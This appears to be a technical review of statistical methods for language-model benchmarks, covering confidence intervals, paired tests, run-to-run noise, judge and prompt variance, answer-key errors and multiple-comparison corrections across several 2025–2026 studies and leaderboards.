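Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for single accuracies and Bonett-Price intervals for paired differences, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. The default for p-values is the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less cautious than the exact test because it counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. It gives 0.063 when one model wins four questions and the other wins none, and 0.031 when the split is five to none, so B would need a 20-point lead for significance instead of the 24 points the exact test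 requires. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

The low coverage rates partly reflect deliberately difficult conditions. Seven of the 12 simulated accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%, and some paired cases were extremely one-sided. On samples from real benchmarks, the paired bootstrap reached 83.0% coverage with 15 questions, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The warning therefore matters most for tests with a few dozen questions or very one-sided results.

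Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method partly because its worst coverage in any simulated condition was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. This difference could be chance, because each condition had only 300 simulated tests, which gives each figure a standard error of nearly 2 points. The Bayesian method detected somewhat more of the real differences (24.4% against 20.4%) and kept its average false-alarm rate below 5%. A stronger objection to the Bayesian method is that its performance deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, probably because few of its 10,000 random draws fit the data closely when there are many questions.

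Even a well-calibrated method can't get much information from a very small test. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer support tickets, treating results on 120 tickets as the truth and repeatedly sampling 20 of them. The highest-scoring prompt in a sample was an inferior one 43% of the time. With 20 tickets, evalstats ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples, compared with 97% for 80 tickets. On tests as short as AIME, variation between runs of the same model adds more uncertainty.

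### Error bars in charts

Many charts of model scores show error bars of one standard error on each side. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that these bars make readers overconfident. Even when the normal approximation holds, such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true score, but readers often treat a gap between two bars as near-certain evidence of a difference.

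When the error bars of two independent scores with equal standard errors just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals because some AI companies publish error bars without stating what they represent. Arawjo considers 1.96 standard errors a largely accurate way to draw these intervals for large benchmarks, but not for small ones.

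Arawjo also suggests replacing hard-edged bars with gradient plots, in which the color is solid across the 95% interval and fades toward the 99% and 99.9% limits. In earlier experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from such plots than from bar charts with error bars.

Wider error bars can cause readers to miss a real difference if they treat any overlap as a tie, so a chart comparing two models should also show the difference between their scores with a paired interval.

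## Noise from the questions and noise from the model's answers (2025 to 2026)

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and one early random choice can decide whether it ends up right or wrong. Two runs of the same model on the same questions can therefore get different scores. Repeating the test shows how large this variation is, but not how much the score would change with different questions.

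The law of total variance adds up data noise and prediction noise, in that order:

total variance = variance, across questions, of the model's average score + average, over questions, of the variance between its answers

Suppose model E answers each question in one half of a benchmark correctly on 90% of runs, and each question in the other half correctly on 50% of runs. Its accuracy is 70%. Each question's average differs from that by 20 points, so the data noise is 0.2², or 0.04. The prediction noise is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. They add up to 0.21, which matches the 0.7 × 0.3 from the coin-toss formula.

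Model F always gets the same 70% of questions right, so its data noise is 0.21 and its prediction noise is zero. On 1,000 questions, a single run of either model has a standard error of 1.45 points. Averaging unlimited runs would reduce it to 0.63 points for E but leave it at 1.45 for F. An evaluator can't tell the two kinds of model apart from the score alone.

The balance between data noise and prediction noise changes when two models are compared. Suppose model G succeeds 92% of the time on questions where E succeeds 90% of the time, and 52% where E succeeds 50%. G leads by exactly 2 points on every question, so the difference between them has no data noise. Its prediction noise is 0.33, which gives a standard error of 1.82 points with one answer per question, so G's lead could easily be chance. With 20 answers per question, the standard error falls to 0.41 points and the lead is clear.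 Real models never differ this evenly, so how much repeated answers help has to be measured.

### Thirty questions and ten runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the prediction noise on short mathematics tests that researchers were using to show progress in reasoning. AIME'24 has 30 competition questions and AMC'23 has 40, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23. The team ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a program's sequence of random choices.

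They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the range between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if the answers to different questions are independent. The largest AIME value in their main results is 8.9. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model would typically differ by about 7 points, more than the improvement many papers claim.

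Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME'24, which has 30 questions. Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 5 points between runs to 1.6, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Their main base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called R1-Distill, scored 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The coin-toss formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for that score, so the choice of questions must account for about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total to 6.9 points, and more runs could not reduce it below 6.7.

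Changing the temperature shifted a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, shifted it by up to 8. Limits on answer length lowered scores by cutting off long solutions. Scores on AIME'24 also varied across five computing clusters, by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of that variation is probably chance that remained after averaging ten runs per cluster. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, five such averages would typically span about 4 points.

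Developers had chosen these settings independently. Some had averaged 64 runs and others had reported a single run, so a new model's published score was often not comparable with an older model's.

### Which gains from reinforcement learning survived

Many of the claimed improvements came from reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model during training when it reaches a correct answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the published models again under one setup, with ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on larger benchmarks. These are the gains of five models over R1-Distill, from which their developers had trained them. The standard errors in brackets follow from the standard deviations between runs, so they include only prediction noise:

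| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (2.9) | +0.4 (2.4) | +1.5 (2.2) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) | +1.0 (2.1) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) | +8.0 (2.0) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) | +7.3 (1.8) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) | +4.7 (1.9) |

The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of its three versions, and concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better than R1-Distill. They judged that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME'25. This judgment seems a little harsh, since the gain there of 4.7 points is more than twice its standard error, though it would not be significant after correcting for testing five models.

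AIME'25 has 30 new questions, so it can test whether DeepScaleR's gain extends beyond the AIME'24 questions, which ten runs of AIME'24 cannot do. If the true gain varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 30 questions adds 3.7 points of data noise. The 8.3-point gain on AIME'24 would then have a total standard error of 4.5 points and would not quite be statistically significant. The average gain across both exams, 8.2 points with a standard error of about 3.1, would be significant.

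One chart in the paper shows the reported improvements falling inside the spread of R1-Distill's runs. This is a good reason to distrust a score from a single run, but the spread of single runs is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs, which vary only about a third as much.

Reinforcement learning raised scores more for models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Oat-Zero raised the MATH500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, although the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%. LIMR raised the same base model's AIME'24 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its AIME'25 score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such cases as overfitting, in which the training methods suit the familiar test better than new ones.

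The paper names Open Reasoner Zero as the exception that beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on every benchmark, but the paper's results show it ahead on five of six and behind on Minerva, where it scored 31.6% against 34.9%. Supervised training on reasoning written by larger models generalized better. OpenThinker-7B gained 18.2 points over its starting model on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25, far more than either kind of noise would explain.

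### Comparing every pair of models

Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured data noise and prediction noise on a much larger scale in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang collected question-level results for many models on many benchmarks and calculated a paired standard error for every pair of models on the same questions. This all-pairs design produced more than 100,000 comparisons. Wang then plotted each standard error against the model's accuracy, leaving out pairs in which one model was clearly better.

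On most benchmarks the points lie close to a single curve:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. An unpaired calculation gives a standard error about 41% larger.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two models of similar accuracy have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. This distribution is U-shaped, so on most questions the models are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each model's prediction noise on a question is u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p)/2 across questions. The two models together therefore add p(1 − p) of prediction noise to the difference, which equals the variance of a single score.

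For models A and B, which score 70% and 72% on 1,000 questions, the rule gives a standard error of about 1.45 points. This corresponds to about 210 discordant questions and a p-value of 0.17 for B's lead. The line that Card and colleagues fitted in 2020 to much older models gives a similar figure, about 190 discordant questions, for the same accuracies. The earlier examples with 140 and 60 discordant questions therefore describe models that are more alike than usual. A reader who has only the two published scores can use about 2.8 points as a rough threshold for significance, instead of the 4 points from the unpaired calculation.

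The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance disagree more than the rule predicts. Two closely related versions of one programming system disagreed less, because they shared a fixed procedure for selecting answers. Wang's data consist entirely of right-or-wrong scores, and the analysis does not correct for clustered questions.

### Repeated answers help most in paired comparisons

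Data noise makes up most of the uncertainty in a single score, but pairing cancels most of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* has an accompanying data site, which in February 2026 gave these typical standard errors for two sets of programming tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score, total noise | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One model's score, data noise only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
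| Paired difference, total noise | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Paired difference, data noise only | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With one answer per task, a gap on SWE-bench Verified has to reach about 3.7 points to be significant. If evaluators averaged enough answers per task to eliminate prediction noise, a gap of 0.4 points would be enough. This lower figure is only a rough guide because the remaining data noise is so small that it is hard to estimate.

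On MATH500, the standard error from data noise in a paired comparison was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests how well models understand short programs, prediction noise made up most of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise made up most of it at 0.2, but the total was the same. Miller had predicted this shift using hypothetical numbers when advising against low temperatures.

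Wang's clearest case is HumanEval, with its 164 programming problems. These are the results for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

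Neither improvement achieves much alone, because each removes only one of the two kinds of noise.

Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. One run's curve stayed above the other's throughout, but an unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised the z-score to 3.5.

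Many evaluators estimate prediction noise by running a benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. Wang recommends instead calculating the variance between answers separately for each question and averaging those variances. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of the usual estimate. Hochlehnert and colleagues calculated their standard deviations from ten overall scores, so these are typically off by about a quarter.

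The estimate of data noise needs a different correction because, with only a few answers per question, each question's average still contains some prediction noise. This makes the questions seem to differ more than they do. An evaluator with K answers per question can correct for this by subtracting 1/K of the prediction noise from the variance of the question averages. With five answers per question on MATH500, skipping this step gave errors of about 70% in the paired data noise, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

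Averaging over repeated answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough repeated answers, the difference between them will be significant. But if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both will score 100%.

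The average can even favor the less useful model. In another of Wang's examples, one model solves each problem on 10% of attempts, while a second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, at 50%. But if a program can check solutions, as it can for formal proofs, the first model can keep trying until it has solved every problem, while the second will stay at 50%.

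### What an error bar describes

Evaluators disagree about whether data noise belongs in an error bar. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several well-known benchmarks whose intervals include only the variation between runs. One is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for AI agents that work by typing commands. In its reports on new models, OpenAI also calculates some intervals this way and acknowledges that they may be too narrow.

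This is the right method if the goal is to measure performance on the benchmark's own questions. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose full list of questions is public, where the goal is to know those answers. Another example is a set of important unsolved problems, where solving one matters regardless of how the model would have done on a different problem from the same population.

Another, more skeptical argument for leaving out data noise is that the wider population of questions may not exist, in which case it is unclear what an interval for it means. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample of the tasks people care about, and that those tasks vary by use case.

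Miller and Wang disagree, because most people read a score as evidence of an underlying ability. In Wang's example, model A gets a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets a random 52. Both models always give the same answers when rerun, so there is no prediction noise, and an interval based on repeated runs has zero width. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but luck could easily produce a lead of two, so the lead is no reason to expect B to do better on the next 100.

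This is the stronger position for most uses. The objection from Siska and colleagues shows that sampling error is only part of the uncertainty about real tasks, which is a reason to widen the intervals while still including sampling error.

Keller and colleagues, in their February 2026 publication for NIST, avoid the dispute by asking evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy concerns the fixed questions, so only prediction noise counts. Generalized accuracy concerns all similar questions, so data noise counts as well. For model E on 1,000 questions, the two standard errors would be:

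| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy (points) | Generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.63 |

The usual confidence interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. An interval from repeated runs is too narrow for any claim about similar questions.

### NIST's model of abilities and difficulties

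Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other sciences have long used. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. Each language model has its own ability, and the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve. A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time.

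The analyst fits one statistical model to all the language models' answers, so every language model helps to estimate how hard each question is. NIST tried this with 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar to the plain averages, but the intervals were narrower.

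These intervals may be too narrow, however, if a few questions are far harder than the assumed bell curve allows. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data, which can also reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or what is hard for models may differ from what is hard for people.

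The same analysis separates data noise, which comes from the questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's answers. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Sampling more answers per question would therefore narrow the interval more on the logic task, and adding new questions would help more on the table task.

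Some benchmarks show more variation between runs than any of these coin-toss calculations allow. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found this on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. A statistical model with an extra parameter for the additional variation fitted the results from both much better. When runs vary this much, an interval that treats every answer as an independent coin toss is too narrow.

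### Prompts and judges

An evaluator who uses one prompt for every question cannot average out the effect of that prompt by adding questions. The same applies to a judge, a second language model that grades the answers. Messing includes both in a formula for the variance of an average score, which in shortened form is

variance = question variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + interactions

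for N questions, V prompts and M judges. The interactions cover cases such as a judge that is strict only on certain questions.

Suppose the question variance is 0.21 and the choice of judge shifts scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge, the standard error is 2.5 points on 1,000 questions and still 2.0 points on 100,000. Using three judges on the original 1,000 questions reduces it to 1.9 points and costs far less than running 100,000 questions.

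Messing measured these components using 141 answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

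In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide. The size of the correction is uncertain because three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary. The correction also applies to scores, not directly to differences between models. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels a judge's strictness if the judge is equally strict with both, but it doesn't cancel a preference for one model's style.

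More data can make a confidence interval less reliable if the interval ignores variation between judges and prompts. Messing had language models judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The goal was to estimate the average result over three judges and five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra pairs narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

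Developers can exploit the same error. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants and published only the best, chance in the human votes would raise its rating by an expected 45 points. Messing projects that this advantage would fall to 10 points with 3,464 votes per model. With a single judge and prompt in place of the voters, it would fall only from 56 points to 41.

Prompts had little effect in Messing's analysis of MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Unusable answer formats probably also caused many of the losses in the medical comparisons.

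For AI agents, the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, is the equivalent of the prompt. Terminal-Bench 2.0's published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in its ranking. After Messing added the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16, although overlap does not rule out a significant difference. A company that has already chosen its harness has no reason to include this variation, but a claim that one model is the better agent in general has to hold for more than one harness.

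Averaging over judges doesn't remove mistakes they all share. Messing's method measures how much the judges disagree, and only a comparison with correct answers or human ratings can show whether they are right.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Errors in the answer key bias a benchmark's scores by an amount that does not depend on the number of questions. *UniCode* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for code reasoning, gives an example in which 6% of tasks are faulty. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks passes half of the faulty ones, so its expected score is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 50%, or 78.2%. With more than about 2,000 tasks, this 1.8-point bias exceeds the 95% margin of error, so the interval around a typical score no longer includes the correct value.

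If the faulty tasks affect two models equally, the bias mostly cancels in a comparison and the gap between them shrinks slightly. Real faults are often larger and affect models less evenly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of them. The most common problem was a test that rejected correct solutions because it required a detail missing from the task description, such as a specific function name. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

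A model can pass such a test if its training data included the answer. The tasks come from public software projects, whose code model developers also use for training. OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (6.0 points).

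A significance test cannot detect that a model has memorized leaked answers, and it may make the resulting lead look like strong evidence that the model is better. Suppose two models are equally good at 70%, but one has memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions. Its score rises to 73%. On a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, a 3-point lead is far beyond chance, and a paired test would correctly show that the scores differ, even though the leak caused the difference.

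OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation that July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the retraction to broken tasks. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

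The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, so faults can raise a score as well as lower it. An analyst therefore can't correct the ranking by assuming that every model lost the same number of points.

Removing faulty questions can change which model ranks higher. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study in which Balepur and colleagues used a program called BenchMarker to find badly written questions in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing those questions changed the model rankings more than removing the same number at random. Part of the effect could come from a change in content or difficulty, because the flawed questions may have covered different material from the rest.

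Repairing the questions was harder. When language models rewrote questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the share with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but BenchMarker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

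## Rankings of many models and multiple comparisons (2025 to 2026)

A ranking of many models is likely to contain false leads even when the answer key is perfect, because it involves so many comparisons. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models form 15 pairs and nine form 36. An analyst who tests every pair at the 5% level has a 5% chance of falsely claiming a difference for each pair of equally good models.

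The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false claim in the whole set. For m independent tests it is 1 − 0.95^m. The pairs in a ranking are not independent, because a model that was lucky with the questions beats several others at once, so false claims bunch together in fewer rankings. If all the models are equally good and their scores are equally correlated, the rate is the chance that the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of a difference:

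| Equally good models | Pairs | False claims on average | At least one, if pairs were independent | At least one, in a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 26% | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.8 | 54% | 37% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 84% | 57% |
| 13 | 78 | 3.9 | 98% | 76% |

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equal models 2,000 times, with 400 shared questions each time. At least one of the six pairwise tests produced a false claim of a difference in 19% of the runs, close to the 20% in the table. Real models are seldom all equal, which leaves fewer chances for a false claim, but nobody knows in advance which pairs are equal.

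### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose an analyst tests all six pairs of four models and sorts the p-values. Four of the six are below 0.05. Each correction replaces 0.05 with a stricter limit:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
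| 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.22 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.60 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant pairs** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of six tests uses a threshold of 0.05/6. The chance of at least one false claim, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related.

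Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's limit of 0.05/6. If it passes, the analyst compares the next smallest with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass and 0.019 fails. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. For example, if three of the six pairs are truly equal, at most three other pairs can come before the first of them, so the method tests that pair at 0.05/3 or less. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for hand calculation.

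The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all claims. Its limit for the k-th smallest of m p-values is 0.05 × k/m. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit, here 0.019, and declares that comparison and all those with smaller p-values significant. The proof requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, and comparisons between pairs of models don't strictly meet either condition.

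The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate depends on how much harm a false claim would do. A developer screening 50 variants can control the false discovery rate, because a few false positives are tolerable if later tests will catch them. A company announcing that its model beats five named competitors needs to control the family-wise error rate, because readers will take each claim separately.

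### One analysis for all the models

Mandujano Reyes also proposes testing all the models together before looking at any pair, with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It describes each score as

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + residual

The question effect is the difficulty that all the models share on a question. The test divides the spread of the models' averages, scaled by the number of questions, by the variation that remains in the scores after subtracting the model and question effects. This ratio, F, is about 1 if the models are equally good and larger if they differ. With only two models, F is the square of the paired t statistic, so the method extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models.

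Mandujano Reyes tried this on six older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using their published answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The scores ran from 23.8% to 29.1%, and the analysis gave an F of 4.45 and a p-value of 0.0005. Without the question effect, the same scores gave an F of 2.90 and a p-value of 0.013. The differences between the models were the same in both analyses, but accounting for question difficulty reduced the leftover variance by about a third. The Friedman test, which doesn't assume a continuous score, gave practically the same p-value as the first analysis.

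A significant F-test shows only that some difference exists, so the pairwise tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly without a correction, and 3 did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

Some analysts would use a mixed model, which treats subjects and questions as random draws from a wider population and can handle clusters of unequal size. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one with a term for each of the 14 subjects but none for questions. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired test gives. Adding a question-level term reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

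Every model answers the same mix of subjects, so a hard subject lowers all the scores equally and cancels out of any difference between them, whether or not the analysis includes a term for subject. Without a term for each question, the analysis ignores the pairing, because it treats two models' answers to the same question as no more alike than their answers to two different questions from the same subject. The statistical model that Keller and colleagues fitted for NIST avoids this problem by giving every question its own difficulty.

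Mistral-7B-v0.1 led Yi-6B by 3.8 points. After the Bonferroni correction, this lead was significant in the paired tests but not in the full mixed model, where its p-value of 0.0034 was just over the limit of 0.0033. Holm's limit for this p-value, the third-smallest of 15, is 0.0038, so the lead would be significant in both analyses with Holm's correction.

### Nine models on MMLU

When question-level results are missing, the correction can also hide real differences. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free program for comparing evaluation results, reanalyzed nine MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. Only the averages were public, so Chandrahas rebuilt each model's results as 14,042 ones and zeros with the right total and ran unpaired tests on all 36 pairs, with Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant:

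| Higher model | Lower model | Gap (points) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The three p-values are identical because of how software usually reports Holm's correction. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests remaining, rather than lowering the significance threshold, and raises any corrected value that would fall below the one before it. Here, the second and third values were raised to match the first.

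Before correction, the unpaired formula gives each of these gaps a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all eight neighbors would have counted as different. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because a paired test would normally be more sensitive. The actual number may well be zero. If the paired standard errors have the typical size in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, about that of one model's score, all three gaps would have p-values of about 0.002 or less and would survive the correction. This assumes that the questions are independent and that Meta tested every model in the same way. Chandrahas notes that the table doesn't make clear whether Meta did.

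### Thirteen models on legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen models on 413 questions about US law and includes the paired results that the MMLU table lacked. Each model could search the web and a database of court decisions. A language model graded the answers against criteria written by attorneys, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and its citations passed a check.

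Drozdov and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each of the twelve pairs of neighbors:

| Rank | Model | Correct | Only this model right / only the next one right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 52 / 39 | 0.173 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 50 / 44 | 0.536 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 57 / 27 | **0.001** |
| 4 | GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 53 / 51 | 0.845 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 58 / 54 | 0.705 |
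| 6 | MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 51 / 42 | 0.351 |
| 7 | GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 49 / 39 | 0.286 |
| 8 | Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 50 / 42 | 0.404 |
| 9 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 51 / 41 | 0.297 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8% | 43 / 21 | **0.006** |
| 11 | Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 33 / 32 | 0.901 |
| 12 | Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 31 / 20 | 0.123 |
| 13 | GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | | |

Only two of the twelve neighboring pairs differ significantly, and Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the results support tiers better than a strict order. They mention no correction for the twelve tests. With Bonferroni or Holm, only the gap between ranks 3 and 4 remains significant. With Benjamini-Hochberg, both gaps remain significant, because the second-smallest of the twelve p-values is below its limit of 0.0083.

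The other ten results are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about 3 points, and the two disagree on 22% of the questions. Detecting a true lead of that size with 80% power would require about 1,900 questions. Each question took about four hours of attorneys' time, so the additional 1,500 would take about 6,000 hours.

Each model answered each question once. The spread of these single answers already includes variation between runs, although Drozdov and colleagues describe their standard errors as leaving it out. Repeated answers would be needed to measure how large that variation is or to reduce it by averaging.

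The p-values don't account for disagreement between graders, which is a separate source of error. In a trial, the grading model agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 86.7% of 45 answers, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves.

### Tiers

Tiers suit such results because they fit in a table and keep readers from treating first and second place as different when the data don't show a difference. Here, drawing a line at each significant gap between neighboring models gives a top tier of three models, a middle tier of seven and a bottom tier of three.

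But two models can each be statistically tied with a third and still differ significantly from each other. Suppose a gap has to reach 2 points to be significant, and models A, B and C score 72%, 70.5% and 69%. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C by 3 points. Non-overlapping tiers can't represent all three results.

The middle tier of *Legal Research Bench* is a chain of this kind, with six ties linking GLM-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 10.4 points lower. GLM-5.2 answered 129 questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86. Even if the two had no correct answers in common, the least favorable case for finding a difference, 215 questions would be discordant and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.003. The tiers group these two models but separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Kimi K2.6, which scored only 5.3 points below it.

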